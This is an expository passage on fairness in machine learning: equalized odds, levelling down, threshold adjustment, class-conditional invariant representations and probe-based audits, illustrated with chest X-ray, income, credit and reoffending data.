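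A less informative test can fail the conditions. With the three kinds of X-ray, only 47% of the people referred in group 1 are sick, so no calibrated score can put them all above 50%. To meet the conditions, the hospital could refer at most 76% of the doubtful X-rays in each group, chosen at random. Reich and Vijaykumar conclude that the two criteria are easier to reconcile with better features and harder to reconcile when features are removed.

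The algorithm first finds the pair of error rates with the lowest loss that meets the conditions. It then moves people between score values, partly at random, so that the scores stay calibrated, produce those error rates at the cut-off and differ as little as possible from the original scores. On the COMPAS data, with a cut-off of 0.54, this equalised error rates between black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated.

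They also simulated a lender, using a national survey with over 1,800 variables to predict whether people could pay their housing and utility bills two years later. The groups were people with and without education beyond secondary school, and the aim was equal TPRs only:

| Method | Lender's loss | TPR, more / less educated |
|---|---|---|
| All features, no constraint | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% |
| All features, equal TPRs and calibration | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% |
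| Sensitive features removed, no constraint | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% |

Adding calibration to equal TPRs did not increase the lender's loss. Removing the sensitive features, a common practice, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy people in both groups, and it didn't equalise anything.

Reich and Vijaykumar's method suits a producer of risk scores who knows the user's cut-off but can't change it. The method can allow for some uncertainty about the cut-off by giving nobody a score within a certain range, but this makes the scores less accurate. A hospital that sets its own thresholds has no reason to accept less detailed scores, because a separate threshold for each group gives the same referrals and leaves the risk estimates unchanged.

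### When one group is harder to predict

So far the groups in the example have shared one ROC curve. Now suppose both groups have a base rate of 50%, but group 2's X-rays are harder to read, so its sick and healthy people have means of +0.5 and −0.5 instead of +1 and −1. Accuracy is no longer lost to a difference in prevalence. Each group's best cut-off is 0, with an error rate of 15.9% in group 1 and 30.9% in group 2.

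No decision rule based on group 2's X-rays can match group 1's error rates, but group 1 can match group 2's by making worse decisions than its X-rays allow. The least harmful way to satisfy equalized odds is therefore to leave group 2's decisions unchanged and make group 1's less accurate. In group 1, the hospital refers everyone with a feature above 1.27, refers nobody below −1.27, and tosses a coin for the 59% in between.

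| | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 15.9% | 30.9% | 23.4% |
| Equal TPRs only | 16.4% | 31.6% | 24.0% |
| Equalized odds | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

Equalized odds adds 150 mistakes per 1,000 people in group 1 and prevents none in group 2. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down, which means reaching fairness by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst. It happens because the common point can't lie above the lower curve. Equalising only the TPRs avoids nearly all the loss, as in the credit example, but leaves FPRs of 11% and 42%.

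An invariant representation has the same limit and imposes it on every score computed from it, because the encoder discards information before anyone can use it. Parikh and colleagues name levelling down as a known risk of class-conditional alignment. With thresholds, the hospital discards the information only when it makes the referral and still has the better risk estimates for group 1.

Matsui Smola and Smola turn the geometry into a linear program, an optimisation that standard software solves quickly. They estimate each person's risk with a model that wasn't fitted to that person. In each group they then draw the threshold at random from the scores that occur there, with a separate weight for each threshold. The group's TPR, FPR and selection rate are averages over these thresholds, so they are linear in the weights. The program finds the weights that make TPR − FPR as large as possible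 within a set limit on unfairness, and it can require exactly equal error rates. They ran it on ten random splits of each of three datasets:

| Dataset and groups | Best TPR − FPR in the two groups | Smaller value / larger |
|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), men and women | 0.633 and 0.730 | 0.868 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), black and white defendants | 0.369 and 0.306 | 0.829 |
| Income (ACS, California), white and non-white respondents | 0.644 and 0.636 | 0.989 |

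In all 30 runs, the best separated decision had a TPR − FPR equal to the smaller of the two values. It could not have been larger, but it could have been smaller if the curves had crossed so that the harder group's best point lay outside the other group's region. Exact separation therefore reduced TPR − FPR only for the easier group.

The ratio in the last column measures how much the two groups differ in predictability. It leaves out the loss that comes from prevalence, so it doesn't show that separation removes 13% of the signal on Adult and 1% on ACS. In the example with base rates of 10% and 50%, the groups share a curve, so the ratio is exactly 1, yet separation lowers accuracy by 2.4 points. Matsui Smola and Smola expected the ratio to measure the full loss from separation, and list this among their predictions that failed.

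The loss can be far larger when there are many groups, because adding a group can only shrink the range of error rates that all of them can reach. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, applied equalized-odds thresholds to four prediction tasks on American census data, with groups defined by race, sex and the two combined. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst-served combination of race and sex. Part of this loss comes from ignoring base rates. Balanced accuracy, which gives the positive and negative classes equal weight, fell less, by 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively.

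Tomar also compared each combined group's accuracy under the two models to see whether one group accounted for most of the loss. No group stood out by more than could be expected from rerunning the audit with a different random seed. The result is worse than ordinary levelling down because the worst-served people also lost accuracy. Some of the groups were small, which makes their curves and thresholds unreliable. Even so, of the cases where the thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex, only 1.7% kept accuracy within one point of the unconstrained model.

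*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives a linear program that lets the groups' error rates differ by up to a chosen tolerance. In the example with hard-to-read X-rays, a tolerance of 5 points would lower group 1's error from 30.9% to 25.9% and leave group 2 unaffected. Allowing a tolerance can also remove the need for coin tosses, as 5 points did in one of the paper's examples.

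### When the model has already thrown the information away

Adjusting thresholds can't restore information that the model failed to keep. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where this makes the method fail. In one version, a hospital refers patients from two equally large groups, in which 5% and 95% of people are sick, and a test is right for 90% of people in each group. Referring people on the test alone satisfies equalized odds with an error rate of 10%. But group membership predicts sickness even better than the test does, so a model trained only to minimise errors refers everyone in the 95% group and no one in the 5% group, and is right 95% of the time. Its predictions don't distinguish sick people from healthy people within a group, so once the hospital equalises the error rates, its decisions are no better than guessing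 and are wrong half the time.

The problem disappears if the model outputs risks instead of yes-or-no answers. In the high-prevalence group, the risk is 99% for people who test positive and 68% for people who test negative. In the other group, the risks are 32% and 1%. A threshold of 80% in the first group and 20% in the second reproduces the test results exactly. The proof that adjustment is optimal assumes a good estimate of risk, which a model that is only good at yes-or-no decisions may not provide.

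Having a model predict risks isn't always enough. Woodworth and colleagues' second case restricts the model to a few features, or limits the size of its weights, and the model again uses only group and ignores the test. Something similar could happen with an image model if a patient's sex is easier to recognise than the disease. A hospital can check for this with the AUROC within each group. This doesn't measure the loss caused by differences in prevalence, but in Woodworth and colleagues' case it would be 0.5 for the model that uses only group, against 0.9 for the test.

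If the model fails that check, the developer has to apply the constraint during training. Woodworth and colleagues propose training on half the data with a limit on how far the error rates may differ, then using the other half to adjust the thresholds or relabel answers at random. If the first step leaves a gap of 3 points, closing it completely adds at most 3 points of error. The second step is still useful because a complex model can match the error rates on its training data but not on new patients, and an adjustment with only a few parameters is much less likely to have this problem. The first step is computationally intractable in general, so developers have to use approximations, which weakens the case for it in practice.

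Real models seem to fail this way only rarely on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on census and medical-survey data, using ordinary training and five fairness methods, among them the learned representations of Zemel and colleagues. Earlier comparisons had often given the fairness methods a better underlying model or allowed them larger gaps between groups. To remove both advantages, Cruz and Hardt reset every model's thresholds for accuracy alone, took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to each level of fairness. On every dataset, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. The learned representations could reach small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy. Matsui Smola and Smola likewise found that a leading method of constrained training only matched their linear program when both minimised errors under equalized odds.

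Cruz and Hardt suggest that the best models for tabular data already estimate risk almost as well as the features permit, which is the condition the theory requires. They didn't test images or text, the data for which people most often want invariant representations, so a hospital working with chest X-rays should run the comparison itself instead of relying on their results.

### Better data for the harder group

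Under equalized odds, better data on the harder group can reduce errors for both groups. In the earlier example with base rates of 50% in both groups, a better scanner that moves group 2's means from ±0.5 to ±0.75 lowers group 2's error from 30.9% to 22.7%. Group 1's error falls by the same amount, because the hospital no longer has to degrade its decisions for group 1 as much. A better scanner for group 1 would change neither group's error. Hardt and colleagues advise investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

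What to collect depends on why the group is harder to predict. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides the gap between groups' errors into three parts. Variance comes from having too few examples, and data from more patients will reduce it. Bias comes from a model that doesn't suit the group, and a different model may fix it. Noise is the uncertainty left even with the best possible model, because the features don't settle the outcome. If breast tissue hides the disease on an X-ray, collecting more of the same X-rays won't reveal it, and the hospital needs another measurement, such as a scan from a different angle or a blood test. When noise differs between groups, the only other way to close the gap is to add bias or variance to the group with less noise, as the coin tosses do in group 1.

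The hospital also needs enough data to set the thresholds. Woodworth and colleagues show that the sample required grows in inverse proportion to the share of the rarest combination of group and outcome, which in the original screening example is sick people in group 1. With 100 of them, a measured TPR of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so the hospital could believe it had equalised the rates when they still differed by several points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 sick people, or about 16,000 members of group 1.

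## Training the representation and checking that it is invariant

Adjusting thresholds doesn't help a data owner who releases encodings, so the encoder has to be trained for class-conditional invariance. Training reduces a measure of how far apart the two groups' encodings are, computed separately for sick people and healthy people. This distance is hard to measure well, and some popular methods leave nearly all the group information in the encodings after training.

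### One adversary for each outcome

The usual approach trains a second model, called an adversary, to guess a person's group from Z, and trains the encoder to make those guesses worse. Zhao and colleagues call their class-conditional version CFAIR. An encoder g turns the X-ray into Z, and a label predictor h uses Z to predict the disease. One adversary, h₁, guesses group among sick people, and another, h₀, guesses it among healthy people. Training looks for

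min over g and h, max over h₀ and h₁, of BER(h) − λ × [BER₀(h₀) + BER₁(h₁)].

The balanced error rate (BER) is defined here as the sum of two error rates. For the label predictor, these are the FPR and FNR. For an adversary, they are the share of each group that it places in the other. The weight λ controls how much prediction error the developer accepts in return for invariance. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1,000 on the Adult income data.

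An adversary that ignores Z has a BER of 1, and the best possible adversary has a BER of 1 minus the total variation distance between the groups' encodings in its outcome class. With perfect adversaries, the encoder therefore minimises prediction error plus λ times the sum of the two distances. This target is right because each distance caps the gap in TPR or FPR that any rule computed from Z can have. But an adversary can have low accuracy even when a real gap remains. In the earlier example where the distance among sick people was 6 percentage points, the hospital's rule had a TPR gap of 6 points, yet the best adversary would identify the correct group for only 53% of people, with the groups weighted equally.

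The encoder and the adversaries need opposite updates, and a gradient reversal layer provides both in a single pass. For each small batch of patients, the training program computes the encodings, sends all of them to the label predictor, and sends sick people's encodings to one adversary and healthy people's to the other. It then works backwards from the errors to calculate how to change each weight in the network. The reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversaries, passes encodings forward unchanged but multiplies the adversaries' correction signal by −λ on its way back to the encoder. The same step therefore improves the adversaries and makes the encoder reveal less about group. The developer discards the adversaries after training, and encoding a new patient's image doesn't require knowing the patient's group or outcome.

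Error counts jump instead of changing smoothly, so this procedure can't minimise them directly. Zhao and colleagues use log loss instead and give more weight to people in rarer classes. The adversaries predict group, so their classes are the two groups. Of the 600 sick people in the original screening example, 500 belong to group 2, so an unweighted adversary could reach 83% accuracy by always predicting group 2. The weights remove the advantage of doing this.

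### How a single adversary can miss two gaps

LAFTR, the earlier method of Madras and colleagues, uses one adversary for all examples. Its loss for equalized odds, given in full in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022), is the sum of the adversary's average absolute errors in the four combinations of group and outcome. Zhao and colleagues found that a version of CFAIR with an ordinary label loss reduced the equalized-odds gap on Adult more than LAFTR did. They say this is because a pair of adversaries is stronger than one and log loss makes better use of the data than absolute error.

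A single adversary also has a blind spot if it sees only Z, as it does in that formula. Suppose the groups differ in opposite directions among sick and healthy people:

| | Clear | Doubtful | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, group 1 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Sick, group 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Healthy, group 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Healthy, group 2 | 85% | 13% | 2% |

If the hospital refers doubtful and abnormal X-rays, the TPR is 85% in group 1 and 80% in group 2, while the FPR is 10% and 15%. But when sick and healthy people are weighted equally, 52.5% of X-rays are clear, 21.5% doubtful and 26% abnormal in both groups. A single adversary that receives only the representation therefore can't predict the group better than chance, and it gives the encoder no training signal to remove the gaps. A separate adversary for each outcome would detect both gaps. A single adversary that also receives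 the true outcome would detect them too, because it could apply different rules to sick and healthy people.

### Penalising the distance directly

The developer can avoid training an adversary by calculating a distance between the groups' encodings. The most popular choice is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function k(z, w) that is close to 1 when two encodings are similar and close to 0 when they are not. The squared distance is

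MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

If the encodings have the same distribution in both groups, people are on average as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and MMD² is zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD² is zero only if the distributions are the same. For the three kinds of X-ray, the kernel could be 1 for two X-rays of the same kind and 0 otherwise, which makes MMD² the sum of the squared differences in proportions. If the proportions are 26%, 30% and 44% in one group and 20%, 30% and 50% in the other, MMD² is 0.06² + 0.06², or 0.0072. To train for class-conditional invariance, the developer calculates MMD² between the groups separately for sick and healthy people and adds both values to the loss.

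*Kernel-based Equalized Odds* (Ni and Huo, 2025) argues for using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the penalty. MMD is calculated from a formula, so it doesn't rely on an adversary that might be too weak. The computing time grows with the square of the number of people, though faster approximations take time proportional to the number of people. Total variation distance is closer to what the developer cares about, but when the groups' encodings don't overlap at all, it gives the encoder no direction for improvement, whereas MMD still can. Small training batches cause problems for both penalties and adversaries. A batch of 32 patients, half from each group, contains on average only one or two sick people from group 1, so any comparison among sick people is very noisy unless the developer uses larger batches or oversamples sick people.

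Ni and Huo also propose a single kernel measure of equalized odds. It mixes each group's sick and healthy encodings in the proportions found in one reference group, then takes the MMD between the two mixtures. They prove that the error in estimating its square shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size and grows only slowly with the number of input features. The bound holds for all encoders of a given type at once, so it covers the one that training produces. The paper has no experiments.

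Mixing the outcomes gives this measure the same blind spot as the single adversary. Suppose the reference is group 1, where 10% are sick. Among sick people, 11% have clear X-rays and 39% have doubtful ones in group 1, compared with 20% and 30% in group 2. Among healthy people, the figures are 90% and 8% in group 1, and 89% and 9% in group 2. Both mixtures then contain 82.1% clear and 11.1% doubtful X-rays, so the measure is zero. But if every X-ray that isn't clear is classified as positive, the TPRs are 89% and 80%. Since a value of zero doesn't guarantee equal error rates, two separate MMDs, one for each outcome, are safer.

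### Normalizing flows

Adversaries and kernels both estimate the distance between the groups' encodings from samples. In *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), the encoder is a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose effect on a probability density can be calculated exactly. A developer who knows the density of the inputs in each group can therefore calculate the density of the encodings and the distance between the groups. No adversary can identify the group correctly more than (1 + d)/2 of the time, where d is the total variation distance and both groups are weighted equally. Adversarial training provides no such limit, because it shows only that adversaries of the type used in training do badly.

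An invertible map preserves the total variation distance between two distributions, so using one map for everybody would leave the groups as easy to tell apart as before. Each group therefore needs its own flow, and the hospital has to know a patient's group to encode the image, which is also the main practical drawback of separate thresholds. The limit on how well an adversary can identify the group also depends on density estimates, which are much easier to get right for a few census variables than for an image.

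Parikh and colleagues made the method class-conditional by reducing the divergence between the groups separately within each label. A weight γ between 0 and 1 serves the same purpose as λ. For the X-rays, they raised the penalty gradually over the first ten passes through the data. From the saved versions of each model that kept at least 90% of the unconstrained model's AUROC, they chose the one with the smallest MMD in its worse outcome class. Without a minimum AUROC, this selection would favour encodings that contain no information.

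The estimated densities for the tabular data imply that no adversary should be right more than 52% of the time on Taiwanese credit, which rules out error-rate gaps above about 4 points. The limit for COMPAS is 60%, which still allows gaps of up to 20 points. The tabular figures need some caution because the paper's numbers conflict. For Adult, the summary gives a within-class probe AUROC of 0.55 and an error-rate gap of 8 points for the conditional flow, but the list of individual runs gives AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.83 and gaps of 41 to 48 points. The X-ray figures have no such discrepancy.

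### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer who sets λ to 10 can't tell in advance how large a gap will remain. In *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019) let the user limit how much information Z carries about group, and adjust the penalty weights during training to meet that limit. They show that many earlier methods, including LAFTR, are approximate versions of the same problem with the weights fixed beforehand.

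Their analysis also explains how adversarial training can fail. They work with marginal invariance, but the argument carries over to people with the same outcome. There, the information left about group is

I(A; Z | Y) = H(A | Y) − adversary's log loss + ℓ,

where ℓ is the amount by which the adversary's log loss exceeds the lowest possible. The developer can calculate the first two terms but not ℓ. If the adversary is weak, its log loss is high, the first two terms nearly cancel, and the remaining information is all in ℓ. Song and colleagues also offer a limit that needs no adversary. It restricts everything Z can carry about the person, so it is always valid, but it removes useful information too.

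*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) introduces FRG, a method that adds a statistical test. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap, such as 5 points, and a confidence level, such as 95%. FRG splits the data in two, trains an encoder and then a new adversary on the first part, and runs the adversary on the second part to get a confidence interval for the gap. If the interval's upper limit is within the user's threshold, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

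Keeping the test data separate prevents an encoder from passing only because it fits its own training data. The main guarantee covers demographic parity, and an appendix discusses extending it to equalized odds. For a class-conditional version, the developer would have to run the test separately on sick people and on healthy people, and pass both times. The guarantee still assumes the adversary is the best possible, so ℓ is still unknown. The paper considers known bounds that avoid this assumption but finds them too loose to be practical.

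Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, require I(A; Z | Y) to be exactly zero and derive near-optimal encodings by matrix algebra, without training. But they assume that the data and the group are related only through the outcome. Under that assumption, the raw data already satisfy class-conditional invariance, and so does anything computed from them. Their method instead addresses how to compress the data while limiting how much Z reveals about group overall. It doesn't apply when the data reveal group directly, as when a hospital's X-rays show a patient's sex.

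*FairNVT* (2026) adds random noise to the part of an image embedding that carries group information. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't enforce class-conditional invariance, and relies on measurements to show that error-rate gaps shrink.

### Weighting the outcome classes

Separately from enforcing invariance, CFAIR trains its label predictor to minimise the balanced error rate, which is equivalent to training on a population with a prevalence of 50%. In the example with one normal feature, this gives the cut-off of 0 discussed earlier, where both groups have an error rate of 15.9%, compared with a mean of 13.9% at the best common cut-off. In less symmetrical cases, minimising balanced error doesn't generally equalise FPR and FNR, so accuracy can still differ between the groups.

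Zhao and colleagues want equal accuracy as well as equal error rates, and they prove that when equalized odds holds, the two groups' overall error rates add up to at most twice the BER. But the choice of weights is also a value judgement. Equal class weights treat a missed case as 2.33 times as bad as a needless referral when prevalence is 30%, and 99 times as bad when it is 1%. The hospital should base this ratio on what happens to patients, not on how common the disease is.

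Class weights also distort the predicted risks. They add logit 0.5 − logit 0.3, or 0.85, to everyone's log-odds, so an uninformative X-ray gets a reported risk of 50% instead of 30%. Subtracting 0.85 corrects this, but not the error that invariance causes in each group. Alternatively, a developer can keep the balanced adversaries but train the label predictor with its ordinary loss, as in the CFAIR variant that Zhao and colleagues compared with LAFTR.

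### Auditing with probes

If a probe can recover group from Z among people with the same outcome, class-conditional invariance fails. A probe's failure to do so is much weaker evidence that invariance holds, because a better probe might succeed, so the auditor has to try hard to find one that does.

To check invariance, the auditor should freeze the encoder and train new probes from scratch rather than reuse the training adversary, because the encoder has adapted to that adversary. The probes should be trained on people whose data is used neither to train the encoder nor in the final test. For the X-rays, Parikh and colleagues set aside 10% of the data for the probes and 20% for testing. Many patients had several X-rays, so the researchers divided the data by patient. Otherwise a probe might score well by recognising patients it had already seen.

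The probes also need to be of several types. Suppose Z contains two numbers, which have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, with each of the four sign patterns equally common. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers, can do no better than guess, but a small neural network or a decision tree can get every case right. Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks of different depths, and reported the highest AUROC of any probe.

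A data owner who releases Z has to run the probes on Z. A hospital that uses only one score can run them on R, which may pass even when Z fails. To evaluate their encodings, Madras and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on the frozen Z and measure its error rates. This shows the error rates an indifferent buyer would get, but not what a hostile buyer could do with Z.

A probe's AUROC gives some idea of the harm a hostile buyer could do. If the AUROC is c among people with the same outcome, geometry guarantees that some threshold on the probe's output produces a gap between the groups of at least

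1 − √(2 × (1 − c)).

This follows because a ROC curve that never rises more than d above the diagonal has an area of at most 1 − (1 − d)²/2. If the AUROC is 0.55, a buyer could therefore use Z to create an error-rate gap of at least 5 points. The gap is at least 11 points at 0.60 and at least 68 points at 0.95.

Parikh and colleagues required the upper end of the confidence interval for the probes' AUROC to be at most 0.55, after correcting for multiple tests. They also required the probes' balanced accuracy and log loss to be close to chance. The AUROC interval is wide when any combination of group and outcome is rare. If the test data contain 100 sick people from group 1 and 500 from group 2, the 95% interval reaches 0.56, so even a perfectly invariant representation with a probe AUROC of exactly 0.50 fails. Passing would take at least 154 sick people from group 1 and 770 from group 2,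 even before any correction for multiple tests. If the test data are a fifth of the total, the hospital needs records of about 7,700 members of group 1.

Class-conditional training can fail to reduce the gap in error rates when a group has too few cases. In Parikh and colleagues' experiments, it failed only on Communities & Crime, their smallest dataset, where one group had fewer than 80 rows in the relevant stratum. The average gap rose from 20 to 28 points, and differences between training runs were about as large as the effect of the method.

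### Small gaps with the group information intact

Parikh and colleagues first tried adversarial training on the chest X-rays, with an ordinary adversary and with a class-conditional one. They used eight adversary strengths and five training runs. The probes below try to recover sex among patients with the same label:

| Task and adversary | Probe AUROC, without the condition | Probe AUROC, with the condition | Error-rate gap |
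|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, ordinary | 0.950 | 0.938 | 3.3 points |
| Edema, class-conditional | 0.955 | 0.940 | 7.4 points |
| Cardiomegaly, ordinary | 0.951 | 0.928 | 3.7 points |
| Cardiomegaly, class-conditional | 0.957 | 0.924 | 7.8 points |

The unconstrained models in the main experiments had error-rate gaps of 10.2 points for edema and 9.2 for cardiomegaly. The gaps make adversarial training look largely successful because they cover only the one label predictor trained alongside the encoder. By the formula above, a buyer could use the same encodings to create gaps of at least 61 to 71 points. For a data owner who can't supervise buyers, these encodings are hardly safer than ordinary ones.

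Parikh and colleagues don't know why the adversaries failed and leave the question for later work. Weak adversaries are an obvious possible explanation, given the analysis by Song and colleagues. The results don't show that adversarial training always fails, since the probes might have found less with a different network or training schedule.

To find something that worked, they ran 51 configurations on edema, with one training run each. With a single run each, the comparison can't rank the methods reliably, but it does show several ways in which an audit can mislead. These are some of the results:

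| Method | AUROC for edema | Probe AUROC for sex | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.840 | 0.961 | 0 of 1 |
| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 | 0 of 2 |
| LEACE on random non-linear features | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 | 0 of 3 |
| MMD penalty | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 | 1 of 5 |
| Variational bottleneck with MMD | 0.804–0.806 | 0.502–0.536 | 3 of 3 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 | 3 of 3 |
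| Sex-blind score only | 0.825–0.829 | 0.510–0.512 | 3 of 3 |
| Constant output | 0.500 | 0.502 | 1 of 1 |

LEACE edits a finished representation so that no linear probe can recover group membership. In this study, non-linear probes recovered sex as well after the edit as before it. Applying LEACE to random non-linear features of the encoding helped somewhat. Linear probes then scored close to chance, but non-linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.91. An auditor using only linear probes would therefore have approved a representation from which most patients' sex could be recovered.

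The constant output passes although it is useless, so the auditor also has to set a minimum accuracy. Obliviator, another method for erasing information from encodings, passed all three times but lost much of its ability to detect edema. The one MMD configuration that passed compressed each image to only two numbers.

The variational bottleneck passed for a different reason. It adds random noise, so the same image gets a different encoding each time. The auditors could not determine a patient's sex from one noisy encoding, but the method failed when they had repeated encodings of the same patient, because the noise can then be averaged out. It also failed when they tested the average encoding directly. Any method that relies on noise, possibly including FairNVT, needs to be tested on repeated encodings if buyers could request an encoding more than once.

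### Flows on the X-rays

The class-conditional flows did better than the adversaries. At the strongest setting, they lowered the probe AUROC among patients with the same label from 0.978 to 0.590 for edema and 0.616 for cardiomegaly. By the same formula, a hostile buyer could still create gaps of at least 9 points for edema and 12 for cardiomegaly. None of the 18 representations trained with flows, across both tasks and all settings, met the limit of 0.55, which Parikh and colleagues regard as unrealistic for medical images.

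The scores came much closer to passing:

| Task | Probe AUROC on scores, three runs | Upper limits on test data | Upper limits on development data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 0.510–0.515 | 0.540–0.545 | 0.563–0.591 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.514–0.516 | 0.557–0.559 | 0.606–0.637 |

For edema, the scores passed the test audit in all three runs, while every representation behind them failed. The cardiomegaly scores failed by less than one point, though the probes did no better on them than on the edema scores. They probably failed because of sample size, since far fewer women in the test images had cardiomegaly than edema. On the development data, which contain about a quarter as many images as the test data, even the edema scores would have failed in every run.

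## Accuracy costs measured in experiments

In experiments, training for class-conditional invariance usually brings groups' error rates closer together. Some studies report almost no loss of accuracy, while others report lower accuracy in every group. Much of this disagreement comes from what each study measured and which unconstrained model it used for comparison.

### Early results on income and reoffending

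Zhao and colleagues tested CFAIR, their method with one adversary for each outcome, on two datasets. Adult contains 1994 US census records, and the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000, which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women do. In the COMPAS data, 40.0% of white and 52.9% of black defendants reoffended. They compared CFAIR with an ordinary network, a network trained for marginal invariance, LAFTR, and a version of CFAIR that keeps the ordinary loss for predicting the label. All the models had the same basic architecture. They measured the loss of accuracy by the joint error, which is the sum of the two groups' error rates.

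On Adult, all three methods designed for equalized odds made the gap in error rates small. Full CFAIR also removed nearly all of the gap in accuracy, but its joint error rose sharply. Under every other method, the accuracy gap stayed at about 12 percentage points. On COMPAS, every fairness method lost accuracy as its weight increased, and full CFAIR lost the least.

The difference between the datasets probably has more to do with class weights than with invariance. Full CFAIR minimises the balanced error rate. In Adult, where 24.6% of people are high earners, this makes a missed high earner count about three times as much as a false alarm. In COMPAS, where 46.7% reoffended, a missed reoffender counts only 1.1 times as much. Training on Adult therefore minimised something quite different from the joint error the researchers used to judge the result. The version with the ordinary label loss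 is a better guide to how invariance itself affects accuracy, but the paper shows joint errors only in charts, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

### Seven tasks with widened gaps in prevalence

Parikh and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To widen the gap in prevalence, they removed half the positive cases from the group where the outcome was already rarer, in both the training and the test data. They also varied the prevalences, alignment strength and features, for a total of 1,800 runs on the tabular data and 60 on the X-rays.

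The table gives the results with half the positives removed and the strongest alignment, averaged over three training runs. Each cell lists the unconstrained, marginal and class-conditional results, in that order. The error-rate gap is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR.

| Task | Gap in base rates, points | AUROC | Error-rate gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 8 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 9 / 5 / 1 |
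| Edema | 10 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 10 / 5 / 2 |
| Taiwanese credit | 13 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 8 / 14 / 1 |
| Adult | 25 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 28 / 40 / 8 |
| COMPAS | 30 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 15 / 11 / 4 |
| Dutch census | 42 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 5 / 31 / 3 |
| Communities & Crime | 54 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 20 / 28 / 28 |

Marginal alignment lowered AUROC more where base rates were further apart, with losses ranging from 0.01 on the X-rays to 0.19 on the Dutch census. It also widened the error-rate gap on four of the five tabular datasets. The theory predicts this because equal selection rates force errors on at least one group when base rates differ. Class-conditional alignment lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 on any task and narrowed the error-rate gap on six of the seven.

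The exception, Communities & Crime, is weak evidence against the method because the dataset is small. The test set has 400 communities, and as few as 38 are high-crime communities in the group with fewer black residents. As *KAISEN* (2026) points out, the number of positive cases in the smaller group limits how precisely anyone can measure a gap in TPR. With 38 positives, a measured TPR of 70% has a standard error of about 7 points. The direction of the change also depends on the threshold, since the gap fell slightly, from 27 to 25 points, with a cut-off at a predicted risk of 50%.

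The tabular results as a whole are in more serious doubt, because the conflict noted earlier between the paper's summary and its list of individual runs extends to AUROC. In the list, class-conditional alignment lowers AUROC by about 0.03 to 0.05 on all five datasets and slightly widens the error-rate gap on the Dutch census. By those figures, alignment lowers AUROC more and narrows the error-rate gaps much less than the summary reports. The paper's separate analyses of thresholds, probes and calibration all match the summary, so the list probably comes from a different configuration. It would be worth rerunning the published code before relying on the tabular figures.

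### The same models judged by accuracy

AUROC doesn't measure how many mistakes a model makes, but Parikh and colleagues also report accuracy for the tabular models at two thresholds. These are a predicted risk of 50% and the Youden threshold, which maximizes TPR − FPR on validation data. Each cell gives the unconstrained model first and the class-conditional one second.

| Dataset | Accuracy, Youden threshold | Error-rate gap, points | Accuracy, 50% threshold | Error-rate gap, points |
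|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 78% / 75% | 28 / 8 | 84% / 82% | 39 / 6 |
| Dutch census | 82% / 81% | 5 / 3 | 83% / 81% | 6 / 2 |
| Communities & Crime | 77% / 75% | 20 / 28 | 75% / 76% | 27 / 25 |
| Taiwanese credit | 76% / 73% | 8 / 1 | 85% / 85% | 3 / 2 |
| COMPAS | 64% / 66% | 15 / 4 | 68% / 65% | 14 / 5 |

The 50% threshold is the better test of lost accuracy, because it is the right cut-off when every mistake counts equally and the predicted risks are well calibrated. The Youden threshold weights the positive and negative classes equally, however rare positives are. On the Taiwanese credit data, it is a predicted risk of about 18%. Using it instead of 50% lowers the unconstrained model's accuracy by 9 points, far more than alignment does at either threshold. Alignment appears to improve accuracy on COMPAS because neither model's Youden threshold was chosen to maximize accuracy, and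 the aligned model's happened to be closer to the threshold that would.

At the 50% threshold, class-conditional alignment lowers accuracy by 0 to 3 points on the four datasets where training succeeded. When the outcome is rare, even a small drop can be a large share of the model's improvement over predicting the common outcome for everyone. If about two thirds of the people in Adult are men, as in the version that Zhao and colleagues used, predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 77% of the time. The unconstrained model improves on that by 7 points and the class-conditional model by 5, so alignment removes more than a quarter of the improvement.

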